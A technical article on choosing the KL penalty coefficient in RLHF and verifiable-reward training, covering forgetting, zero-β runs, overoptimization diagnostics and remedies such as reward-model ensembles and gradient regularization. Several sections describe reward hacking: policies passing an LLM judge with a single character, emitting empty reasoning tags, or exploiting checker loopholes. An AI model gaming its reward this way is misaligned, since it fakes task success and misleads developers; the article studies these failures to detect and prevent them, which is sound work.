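A lower benchmark score can mean that a model has lost a skill, or only that it no longer uses the skill by default. InstructGPT's behavior in other languages is an example of the second case. More than 96% of its training prompts were in English, and it often answered in English when given instructions in another language. But it could evidently still write French, because when a user asked in French for a short story about a time-traveling frog, it wrote one in French. GPT-3 responded to the same request with more story prompts.

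The KL penalty does little to prevent a model from switching to another language, as with lists and other stylistic exploits. If the reference model answered a French prompt in English 10% of the time, always doing so would add only 2.3 nats to the KL divergence, a penalty of about 0.05 reward points at β = 0.02.

Solved examples in the prompt can help distinguish a lost skill from a change in how the model answers, because they show the model what kind of answer the test requires. On DROP without examples, the 175-billion-parameter supervised fine-tuned model scored 15.8 and GPT-3 scored 27.5. With examples, the fine-tuned model scored 35.9 and GPT-3 scored 35.3. Supervised fine-tuning had therefore changed how the model answered without examples but had not removed the skill.

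Examples helped the PPO model much less with French, narrowing its translation gap to GPT-3 only from 14.8 to 13.4 BLEU points. This is more consistent with a real loss of skill, but it is not conclusive. BLEU penalizes any translation worded differently from the human reference, and a policy trained to write pleasant English might keep translating freely even after seeing literal examples.

Changes in a model's default behavior can also raise scores. Ivison and colleagues noticed that PPO-trained models were much more likely than DPO-trained ones to reason step by step on mathematics problems, even when the prompt included no example of doing so. They suggest that this may explain PPO's better reasoning scores. If so, part of β's effect on GSM8K scores could come from changes in how often the policy writes out its reasoning rather than in how well it calculates.

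*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) investigated apparent losses in three families of models trained to reason in Greek. Under an early training recipe, a Qwen model kept to one language even when explicitly told to use another, but it still handled English questions in English. An apparent decline in common-sense reasoning came from the format of the answers. The paper concludes that what benchmarks recorded as forgetting was "almost always something else", although one family still scored 3.2 points lower on general ability in Greek after its format was corrected.

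Benchmark averages can hide losses too. If a model forgets the answers to 10% of the questions and learns the answers to another 10%, its score stays the same. Harmon and colleagues therefore compared answers to each question before and after training, and corrected for guessing. On a test with four options, random guesses produce one right answer for every three wrong ones, so a model that gets 20% of the questions wrong has probably guessed correctly on about another 7%. Some of those correct guesses will turn into errors after training even if the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

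Across nearly 30 combinations of models and training methods, Harmon and colleagues found mostly low to moderate forgetting, less than earlier research had suggested. Cultural and factual knowledge suffered most, while mathematics and logic often improved. Larger models generally forgot less, unlike in the InstructGPT results. They did not vary β, so their findings describe forgetting in common practice, not the effect of the penalty.

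Even this method can't establish that the knowledge is gone. Harmon and colleagues note that some errors may come from failing to bring out knowledge the model still has. For instance, a model specialized in programming might answer a question about a president and then continue with code, which makes its answer hard to extract. Supplying examples reduced the problem.

Asking for many answers is a stricter test of whether a skill is lost, because a skill that is no longer the default should still appear occasionally. In the coding experiment by Shen and colleagues, the share of problems the model could solve within 64 attempts fell from 84.8% to 70.3%. The knowledge needed for the problems it could no longer solve may still have been in the weights, but correct programs had become so rare that a user would have had little chance of getting one.

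## Training with a very small or zero β

Many training runs have produced good models with β so low that the KL penalty hardly affects the reward, or with no penalty at all. Most of these successful runs used verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking a final answer or running unit tests, but at least one well-known assistant was trained with a learned reward model at β = 0.001.

### A negligible penalty with a learned reward model

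In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used PPO to train Anthropic's early chat model at sizes up to 52 billion parameters. Their β was one twentieth of InstructGPT's. They thought the KL penalty probably had very little effect during most of training, and might have been unnecessary, because the KL was typically below 100 nats.

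At β = 0.001, a KL divergence of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.1 points. Bai and colleagues used the reward model's score without rescaling it, so a 0.1-point lead corresponds to a 52.5% chance that people prefer the answer. They don't report a run at β = 0, so their view of the penalty's effect rests on this arithmetic.

Other settings slowed the drift. The learning rate was 1% of the pretraining rate, PPO's clipping limit was the usual 0.2, and answers had at most 128 tokens. The reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL. Bai and colleagues point out that this is expected while the policy is near its starting point, because small changes to the policy there affect the reward linearly and the KL quadratically.

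Bai and colleagues still found overoptimization when they split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized policies against the first model while scoring them with the second. The two models gave similar scores early in training, but the second model's scores later lagged behind the first's. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. Some runs with smaller policies became unstable, and the team stopped them early.

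An earlier version of Bai and colleagues' assistant gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. They attribute this to optimizing too much for harmlessness, and they partly fixed it by training on more helpfulness prompts. A normal β would probably not have prevented it, because always giving a reply that the starting model sometimes gives adds only a few nats of KL divergence.

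The larger models improved on every zero-shot benchmark except TriviaQA, and they got better at writing Python although the RLHF prompts contained almost no code. Smaller models got worse. The reward models may have been less accurate on the smaller models' answers, because most of the preference data came from 52-billion-parameter models.

InstructGPT's raters disliked the policy that OpenAI trained at β = 0, so Anthropic's experience doesn't apply to every setup. Reward-model size may be one reason, since InstructGPT's had 6 billion parameters and Anthropic's largest had 52 billion. Anthropic also updated its reward model with new comparisons of answers from recent policies, then trained a new policy from the start. With equal amounts of data, people preferred the policy whose reward model was trained with these newer answers.

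### Reasoning models without a penalty

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train them with verifiable rewards, and now commonly omit the KL penalty when they do. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, describes a run without the penalty that raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from near 0% to 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced the Dr. GRPO algorithm, also sets β to zero, as do *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025).

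| Work | Reason for omitting the penalty | Ablation of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | The policy can move far from its starting point while learning to reason, so the restriction is unnecessary | None |
| *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* | A rule-based checker stays accurate as the policy changes, and omitting the reference model saves memory and computation | None |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | Training was more stable, scores were higher and answers grew longer | With and without the penalty, 7 billion parameters |
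| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | The penalty pulled the policy back to the reference | β = 0.001 against 0, 7 billion parameters |
| *Olmo 3* | Updates are freer, with no overoptimization or instability | No published comparison |

*DAPO* reports how much each of its other changes helped, and together they raised the AIME score from 30% to 50%. Removing the KL penalty was not tested separately, so its contribution is unknown.

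*Olmo 3* cites *GLM-4.5* (2025) as a precedent for removing the KL penalty, and the practice has continued. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, reports that GLM-5 was trained without the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have no reference model. Smaller experiments also omit the penalty. For example, *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (November 2026) used GRPO with a KL coefficient of zero.

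A zero β isn't necessary for good results, however. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists two reasoning models, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, whose developers kept the penalty and still reported substantial improvements. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), 150-million-parameter models trained with PPO had similar mathematics scores at β = 0 and β = 0.001. At both values, the models also came to write almost all their solutions as short programs, one of several formats in their pretraining data. This shift didn't happen at a high β.

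### Why a program needs less restraint than a reward model

*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) provides the most direct comparison between the two kinds of reward, using a task where the model must combine N numbers to reach a target K. With PPO at β = 0 and a program checking the answers, performance kept improving throughout training. With a learned reward model, it improved for 2,500 steps and then fell below the baseline, as the policy produced answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Adding a KL penalty did not solve the problem, because a strong penalty blocked learning and a weak one still allowed the decline.

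The formula for the optimal policy helps explain the difference. Suppose a program scores each passing answer 1 and every other answer 0. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy then gives only passing answers, in the same proportions as the reference. Its KL from the reference therefore cannot exceed 2.3 nats on a problem the reference solves 10% of the time, or 6.9 nats on one it solves once in a thousand tries. A learned reward model can instead give its highest score to a single odd text, which raises the limit to hundreds of nats.

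A loophole in the program also can't score higher than a correct answer. Suppose the reference solves a problem 30% of the time and exploits the loophole 0.01% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, so the loophole's share of the optimal policy's answers never exceeds about 0.03%. But if the reference solves the problem 0.01% of the time and uses the loophole 0.1% of the time, the loophole's share approaches 91% as β falls. Raising β makes both kinds of answer rarer but leaves the loophole ten times as common as the correct solution. We should therefore expect the most exploitation on problems that the policy can barely solve.

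The reward also changes the policy less once the policy succeeds. When rewards depend only on correctness, a GRPO group whose answers are all correct or all wrong contributes no reward gradient. A learned reward model, however, nearly always gives two answers slightly different scores, so training can keep reinforcing small and possibly mistaken preferences.

Developers can make a checker more reliable by choosing problems that are easy to check. *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite its mathematics problems so that every answer was a whole number. For instance, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. This avoids many of the mistakes programs make when comparing complicated formulas.

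### When verifiable rewards fail

*Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model that had to write its reasoning between two tags before answering. The model sometimes left nothing between them, which still passed the format check. When the developers added a reward for length, some answers contained extra pairs of empty tags.

Without the KL penalty, training in the same project collapsed easily, and a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. The paper suggests that the nature of the task may be responsible. The effect of such a small β is surprising, because 100 nats of KL would subtract only 0.01 points. One possible explanation is that when all the answers in a group have the same reward, GRPO's KL term is the only influence on the update. In those cases, a penalty too weak to outweigh a reward might still steady the policy.

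Some verifiers are language models, and a policy can exploit them as it can a learned reward model, even when they are given the correct answer. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged whether the policy's answer matched the known correct answer. The policy learned to pass by writing a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long stretch of meaningless text. Accuracy on the evaluation problems dropped, and training eventually collapsed.

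Other methods train without reference answers. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tested majority voting, which rewards an answer for matching the policy's most common answer to the same problem. Over ten epochs, the policy settled on trivial answers that matched one another and were almost never right. A method that rewards the policy's confidence also failed, and the policy produced repetitive text.

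The KL rose sharply when the confidence-based method failed but stayed low when majority voting failed, so a low KL at β = 0 is not evidence that the reward is working. Under majority voting, the KL increased quickly on the few tokens that state the final answer and much more slowly on the reasoning before them. The total KL therefore changed little, and a small penalty on it would have done little to stop the exploit.

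### When the penalty is too strong

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* shows that a KL penalty can limit a model's improvement. It compares two runs that continued from the same checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model trained at β = 0.001, one with β still at 0.001 and the other with β at 0. With the penalty, the KL fell rapidly toward zero, and the AIME score reached a plateau, according to the *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* survey.

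The same β had almost no effect in Anthropic's experiments. Answer length could explain much of the difference, because KL adds up over tokens. If a 128-token chat answer averages 0.5 nats per token, its KL is 64 nats and the penalty at β = 0.001 is 0.06 points. A 10,000-token chain of reasoning that averages 0.05 nats per token has a KL of 500 nats and a penalty of 0.5 points, which is half the value of a correct answer if the reward runs from 0 to 1. A β of 0.001 may therefore not be a weak penalty for models trained to write long answers.

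This supports *DAPO*'s argument that learning to reason requires a large change. The ideal policy for a binary reward is only a few nats from the starting model, but a real policy learns general habits, such as checking its work, that change the text of nearly every answer. The argument should be weaker if the starting model already has those habits, which is the reason *Aletheia* (2026), which trains models to judge code, gives for keeping β at 0.001. However, Skywork also started from a model that DeepSeek had tuned for long reasoning, and still preferred β = 0.

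A large β can also harm training with a learned reward. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of flipped labels. They used each in turn as a proxy for human judgement and optimized an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against the others with PPO. Their sweep over β measures how well a reward model's accuracy predicted the quality of the policy trained against it, but doesn't report the quality of the policies themselves.

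| β | Rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality | Average of 1/rank for the most accurate reward model's policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

Wen and colleagues suggest that a moderate penalty makes PPO more stable, so better reward models more consistently lead to better policies. But the penalty also limits how much the reward can grow, which makes the most accurate reward model less likely to produce the best policy. Their main experiment also used β = 0 but gave a correlation of 0.61 instead of 0.48, so some of the variation in the table is probably noise.

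One study found that training could collapse at β = 0.5. It doesn't describe the collapse, but suggests that when β is too large, the KL term dominates late in training and stops the reward from growing. The study also used reward models trained with a term that keeps scores near zero, which makes any given β stronger relative to the reward. Lin and colleagues had seen collapses when β was *below* 0.05, so a developer can't tell from a collapse alone whether to raise or lower β.

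### The cost of a reference model

Another reason to omit the penalty is to save memory and computation. The penalty requires a reference model, usually a second copy of the original model, to compute a probability for every token the policy samples. At two bytes per parameter, a second copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 64 gigabytes. Teams that use LoRA don't need the extra copy, because switching off the small added matrices restores the original model.

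The extra computation for a KL penalty may matter less than it seems. In the *Olmo 3* runs, the policy's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and generating them took so long that the hardware for updating the model was idle 75% of the time. A reference model could have run during some of that time, although it would still have needed memory. These requirements don't affect whether the penalty is safe to omit.

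### What limits drift when β is zero

PPO's clipping slows the policy down without keeping it near its starting point. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) makes this precise for training with checkers that sometimes make mistakes. When updates are small, clipping with fixed limits has almost no effect on the direction in which the policy moves. A KL penalty does, because it pushes the log-odds of a wrong answer back toward the reference at a rate of

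β · (current log-odds − reference log-odds)

The KL penalty's pull toward the reference model is very weak when β is small. Suppose a flaw in the checker scores wrong answers 0.01 points higher than right ones on average. At β = 0.001, the penalty cancels that advantage only after the odds of a wrong answer have risen about 22,000-fold (a log-odds increase of 10). With no penalty, the odds would keep rising. The choice between 0.001 and 0 may matter little if training ends before the odds rise that far.

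Training without a penalty depends on slow updates and on stopping in time. *DAPO* used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but raised the clipping limit on increases in a token's probability from 20% to 28%, because the policy's answers to a prompt had become nearly identical under the tighter limit. *DAPO* also found that excessively long answers often contained gibberish and repeated words, so it changed how the loss weights long answers and penalized answers that approached the length limit.

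Training on the policy's own samples also tends to keep the policy close to the starting model. One example is a run at β = 0 with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which had no prior supervised fine-tuning. Its KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed, and Lambert regards this KL curve as healthy.

None of these restraints protects an ability that the training setup discourages. In experiments for *GLM-4.5*, the starting model could already write answers of up to 64,000 tokens. Starting reinforcement learning with a lower length limit made the answers shorter and reduced performance. A final stage at the full length did not restore performance.

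For models that use tools over many turns, developers now worry more about drift between the program that generates answers and the program that trains the policy. The first may run a slightly older version of the policy or compute slightly different probabilities. Lambert describes TMax, a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, in which instability increased beyond ten turns and was absent below five. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. Several newer methods instead exclude tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two programs. This doesn't require a reference model.

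### When a small β is safe

With a verifiable reward, a small or zero β is reasonable if correct answers earn the maximum score and the policy finds them much more often than it finds loopholes. Developers also need a separate test with known answers, because a policy that exploits the checker can have both a high reward and a low KL. A small β is riskier when problems are far beyond the policy's ability, when the reward gives partial credit for format or length, or when it isn't based on an answer key.

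With a learned reward, training with β at or near zero is safe only while the reward model remains accurate on the policy's current answers. A large reward model, short answers, a low learning rate and fresh comparisons can all keep it accurate for longer. With a small reward model that nobody updates, a long run at β near zero is likely to end in overoptimization.

Runs that mix both kinds of reward are harder to judge. Of the roughly 105,000 prompts for the *Olmo 3* reasoning model, about 21,000 were general chat prompts, some without a reference answer, and another language model scored the responses to them from 0 to 1. *Olmo 3* reports no overoptimization without the KL penalty, but its developers couldn't test every combination of data and algorithm, and they tried new algorithmic changes mainly on mathematics. Their conclusion is therefore better supported for mathematics than for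 chat, where the penalty is more likely to be needed.

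## Detecting and correcting a penalty that is too weak

When the KL penalty is weak, the training reward rises whether the model gets better or worse, so developers need measurements that training doesn't optimize to tell which is happening. If those measurements show damage, raising the penalty coefficient β is one of several remedies, but it doesn't suit every cause.

### What to measure

Each of the usual signals can miss some kind of damage.

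| Signal | Warning sign | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| KL per answer | Rises fast or never levels off | Exploits that add few nats, such as always opening with a list |
| KL per token | Rises while length is steady | A change in a few tokens of a long answer |
| Held-out reward model | Its score falls behind the proxy reward | Errors that both reward models share |
| Human ratings | Win rate against the starting model falls | Flaws that raters don't check for |
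| Answer length | Grows while quality doesn't | Exploits that leave length unchanged |
| Repeated n-grams (sequences of n words) | Become more common | Fluent text with bad content |
| Entropy (the variety of next-token choices) | Falls toward zero | Exploits that the policy can word in many ways |
| Benchmarks outside the training domain | Fall below the starting model's scores | Skills that no benchmark covers |

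KL per answer can rise a lot while KL per token barely changes. If answers grow from 200 to 400 tokens at a steady 0.1 nats per token, the KL per answer doubles from 20 to 40 nats, although the wording is no more unusual than before. If an exploit adds 3 nats to each of ten tokens in a 1,000-token answer, the KL per answer rises by 30 nats, but the KL per token rises by only 0.03 nats.

Verma recommends choosing thresholds before a run starts, because these signals usually change 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve breaks. Verma suggests a maximum KL of about 0.5 and a minimum entropy of 0.10 per token, and acting once entropy has been below that minimum for about ten steps. Verma calls these limits starting points, and they come from small runs with programmed rewards. The KL limit is presumably per token, since a limit of 0.5 nats per answer would stop almost any useful run.

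The easiest independent check of quality is to score the policy's outputs with a second reward model that it isn't trained against. Lambert reports that when Anthropic trained reward models on separate halves of the data, the two models' scores diverged after about 150,000 training samples. A second model can be informative even if it is trained on the same data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that optimizing a policy against one reward model may not improve its score on another trained on the same preferences. It also found that ensembles of reward models generalize better when their members' pretraining differs, so a held-out model with a different pretrained base should be a stricter test.

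Human ratings can catch errors that reward models share, but they are noisy. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, so a fall from 50% to 45% is barely detectable. Ziegler and colleagues also warn against evaluating a policy with the same labelers who supplied its training preferences, because training rewards the policy for exploiting quirks in how they label.

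Repetition checks should also compare answers with one another. OpenAI's overoptimized summaries all contained the same misspelled phrase, which a search for repetition within each summary would have missed.

DPO needs two further measurements. Its logs usually show the loss and the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, but Rafailov and colleagues found both almost unrelated to the win rate. The first measurement to add is the average log-probability of the preferred answers. A fall in this average reveals likelihood displacement, though a moderate fall can accompany improvement. The average doesn't show which answers gained the lost probability, so developers also have to sample fresh answers from the policy at each checkpoint and average their log-ratios.

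The two DPO measurements can differ greatly. Suppose training has moved half of the policy's probability to one odd text with a reference probability of e^(−100), halving the probability of every other answer. The log-probability of each preferred answer has fallen by only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, but the KL on fresh samples is about 49 nats.

### Why a rising KL proves nothing by itself

Any policy that learns moves away from its reference, so KL rises in successful runs too, as it did in the OLMo 2 run at β = 0. A low KL doesn't show that a run is safe, because KL stayed low when majority voting failed. Lambert notes that a very large KL usually means a bug or a broken model, but what counts as very large depends on the algorithm and the length of the answers. KL is most informative alongside an independent measure of quality, which shows whether the model still improves as it drifts further.

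### A worked diagnosis

A hypothetical PPO run uses β = 0.01 and a learned reward model. People determine the win rate by comparing the policy's answers with the starting model's.

| Step | Proxy reward | KL per answer (nats) | Length (tokens) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 50% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 12 | 240 | 61% |
| 400 | 1.9 | 45 | 330 | 57% |
| 600 | 2.6 | 110 | 480 | 44% |

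The reward rises throughout, but the win rate falls after step 200, which is the pattern of overoptimization. KL per token rises from 0.05 at step 200 to 0.23 at step 600, so longer answers explain only part of the drift.

An evaluation error can look like the effect of a penalty that is too weak. Verma describes a failure in which the reward rises and the evaluation score falls because the training and evaluation programs format prompts differently. A developer can recognize this error by a high rate of badly formatted answers in evaluation and none in training. Once the developer has ruled it out, four causes remain likely.

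| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| β too small | Repeat the run with β several times higher | KL levels off earlier and the win rate stays near its peak |
| Reward scale too large | Log the rewards as they enter the update, after any rescaling | They vary far more than in earlier runs with the same β |
| Learning rate too high | Halve it and compare checkpoints with equal KL | The win rate at a given KL improves |
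| Faulty reward model | Use it to pick the best of 64 answers from the starting model, and have people compare these with random ones | The picked answers are no better |

A small β and a large reward scale have the same effect, so the log is only useful for deciding which of them to correct. To test whether the learning rate is responsible, runs have to be compared at equal KL, because halving the learning rate will delay the decline whatever the cause.

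The best-of-64 test needs no training and moves only 3.2 nats from the starting model. If the reward model can't rank responses well even at that distance, no β will make it useful. More often, it ranks them well near the starting model and fails further away, and then a higher β or a better reward model would each help.

The penalty may also have the wrong gradient, as happens with some KL estimators when they are used in the loss. Setting all rewards to zero and continuing training from the last checkpoint tests for this, because a working penalty will then bring the KL down.

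If β is the problem, the table can be used to estimate a new value. When β falls slightly, the optimal policy gains β points of reward for each extra nat of KL. In this run, the policy gained 0.083 points per nat up to step 200, 0.027 from there to step 400, and 0.011 after that. At β = 0.01, the reward gained exceeded the penalty in all three intervals. At β = 0.05, the penalty would have exceeded the reward gained after step 200. PPO doesn't follow the optimal curve exactly, so 0.05 is only a first guess. It also makes sense to resume from step 200 instead of step 600, because by step 600 the policy already produces the exploits often.

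### Holding KL at a target

When Ziegler and colleagues wanted a run to reach a chosen KL, they adjusted β at each step:

error = clip((KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2)

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

Suppose the target is 10 nats, the measured KL is 15 and β is 0.03. The relative error is 0.5, which the clip function reduces to 0.2, so β grows by 2%, to 0.0306. If the KL were 9, the error would be −0.1 and β would shrink by 1%, to 0.0297. Clipping keeps one noisy measurement from changing β by more than 2%, but it also slows the controller, so doubling β takes at least 35 steps.

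Ziegler and colleagues used KL targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment. Their policy wrote 24 tokens at a time, so 10 nats was about 0.42 nats per token. For a 300-token answer, the same target would be about 0.03 nats per token.

The adaptive KL controller limits drift from the reference model by raising β when KL exceeds the target. This also compensates for the reward scale, because larger rewards push KL above the target. The controller prevents exploitation of the reward model only if the target is below the KL at which quality peaks. It protects other skills only indirectly, because it measures KL on the training prompts. If β keeps climbing while KL stays above the target, the penalty's gradient is probably wrong.

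Adaptive penalties have since become less common. Lambert traces the idea to the original 2017 PPO paper, which included a version that doubled or halved β to keep the KL divergence near a target. TRL, a popular training library, has removed the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used. Most developers who keep the penalty now use a small fixed β.

### Stopping early and sweeping β

Another way to limit drift is to set a KL budget and stop training when the policy reaches it. To find the budget, a developer can save a checkpoint each time KL doubles, score each one on an independent measure, and use the KL of the best one. This spacing is fine enough if the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted applies, because stopping at half or twice the ideal KL loses less than a tenth of the possible gain. The budget should carry over to similar runs with the same reward model, but not to a different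 algorithm or answer length.

Early stopping addresses drift and exploitation. It also limits the loss of other skills if the scores used to decide when to stop include benchmarks outside the training domain, though mixing in pretraining data or averaging weights protects those skills more directly.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, discard bad settings with a different stopping rule, which automatically ends a trial when KL grows by more than a set percentage for several steps in a row. This rule catches sudden instability but can miss steady drift. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, it rises by 21% from step 10 to step 11, but by only 2% from step 100 to step 101.

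A sweep trains otherwise identical policies at several values of β and picks the one with the best independent score. The proxy reward is unsuitable for this choice because it usually favors the lowest β. Doubling β from one run to the next is reasonable, since some tested value is then within a factor of 1.41 of the best β, which loses at most 8% of the gain on the curve from Gao and colleagues. A sweep can address all three effects of a small β only if the scores measure both the quality of answers and the skills that training might damage.

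Chen and colleagues reduced the compute needed for the search by running it on a small model from the same family as the target. They searched β between 0.0005 and 0.005 together with the learning rate and four other settings, using GRPO on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The average score rose from 58.6% to 73.0% for Llama 3.1 (8B) and from 75.9% to 79.7% for Qwen 2.5 (7B), compared with the default settings of a popular training library. Because all six settings varied at once, it is unclear how much of these gains came from β. Searching on a small model is also less reliable for DPO, because small models overoptimize sooner and may need a higher β than the target.

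### Resetting the policy or the reference

Elastic Reset (2023) repeatedly moves the policy back toward its starting point. It keeps a moving average of the policy's weights, which trails behind the current policy. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the policy with this average, then resets the average to the original weights. In the original tests, the policy recovered quickly after each reset and reached a higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps. The method mainly addresses drift, but it should also help preserve older skills. It doesn't correct the reward model, so the policy can learn the same exploit again.

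ProRL, a 2025 method for reasoning models, resets the reference instead. When the reward stops improving, the current policy becomes the new reference, and the KL penalty starts again from zero. The reset was meant to keep the penalty from outweighing the reward late in training. In theory, resets make a weak penalty even weaker, as in the iterative DPO runs that changed the reference each round.

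Reference resets can nonetheless reduce exploitation, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) found in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used GRPO to train policies to summarize Reddit posts, then compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries using an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model.

| Model | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
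|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

With Pythia 1B, resetting the reference policy worked better than any fixed β and better than lowering β when the reward stalled, so the benefit can't come just from a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to continuing to train after the reward has leveled off. In that phase, the policy moved to regions where small changes in its weights affected the reward less and where the reward model agreed more closely with the gold model. Resetting the reference policy in DPO brought almost no benefit.

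Verma warns that a moving reference no longer ties the policy to the original model's abilities, so resetting the reference is a poor way to preserve them. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) updates the reference gradually, using a moving average of the policy. With either method, developers should also log the KL from the original model, which the training objective no longer measures.

### Combining several reward models

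A KL penalty limits which policies training can reach, but training still optimizes a faulty reward within those limits. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore argues for correcting the reward itself. One way is to train several reward models and distrust their scores for answers on which they disagree.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores: their mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of their variance. The table applies these to a made-up example in which one of five reward models badly overrates an exploit.

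| | Good answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 4 |
| Mean | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Lowest score | 0.60 | 0 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.79 | −0.20 |

The mean still favors the exploit, while the two cautious rules favor the good answer.

Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy with PPO against five reward models of 44 million parameters each. The reward models differed only in their random seeds, and the researchers deliberately made a quarter of the preference labels wrong. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on human preferences provided the gold reward. Without a KL penalty, both cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing quality. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required β = 0.2, which significantly reduced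 quality. A β that is far too low for one reward model can therefore be sufficient for an ensemble.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) gives similar results for reward models that share most of their weights. Optimizing the models' mean score still led to significant overoptimization, and penalizing disagreement among them stopped it. The penalty may discourage good but unusual answers.

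Ensembles of reward models reduce exploitation only of errors that their members don't share. Eisenstein and colleagues found several exploits that persisted because every member made similar mistakes, even when the members came from different pretraining runs. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains that adding members doesn't help in such cases because independent errors average out, but the policy still converges to the one that is optimal for the shared bias. If every member overrates long answers, the policy will still produce long answers. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to avoid the extra memory and computation that ensembles need by estimating uncertainty from a single reward model.

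### Gradient regularization

Ackermann and colleagues also propose replacing the KL penalty with one on the gradient, the direction and rate at which the reward changes as the policy's weights change. Training then maximizes

average reward − γ · ‖gradient of average reward‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward. For two peaks of the same simple shape, one 100 times as sharp as the other, the gradient at an equal distance from the top is 100 times as large and the penalty 10,000 times as large.

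The argument for avoiding sharp reward peaks is that similar answers should have similar quality. If a tiny change to an answer greatly changes its score, the reward model is probably wrong about at least one version. An example is a judge model that accepts a wrong answer when the answer contains extra brackets.

Each update has four steps:

1. Sample answers, score them and compute the gradient as usual.
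2. Shift the weights slightly along that gradient.
3. Compute a second gradient at the shifted weights, using the same answers.
4. Restore the weights and update them with the first gradient plus a correction proportional to the difference between the two.

On mathematics problems, the extra work lengthened a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step slowed by only about 1%.

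Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models and tuned the strength of each method separately. They report chat results as win rates against reference answers and mathematics results as accuracy on GSM8K.

| Task and model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Chat, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
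| Chat, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with answer checker, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics with answer checker, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics with model as judge, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics with model as judge, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Gradient regularization did best in every row. The difference was largest when a small language model judged the answers, the setting where the reward was easiest to exploit. Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell to 1.9%. The chat results are weaker evidence because GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the training preferences and judged the final answers. Reference resets did slightly better than gradient regularization when the reward model was most accurate.

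A growing gradient can also be a warning sign. In an unregularized run with a judge model, the size of the gradient rose as the policy began to exploit the judge. Verma also watches for gradient spikes, but as a sign of instability, so a spike alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

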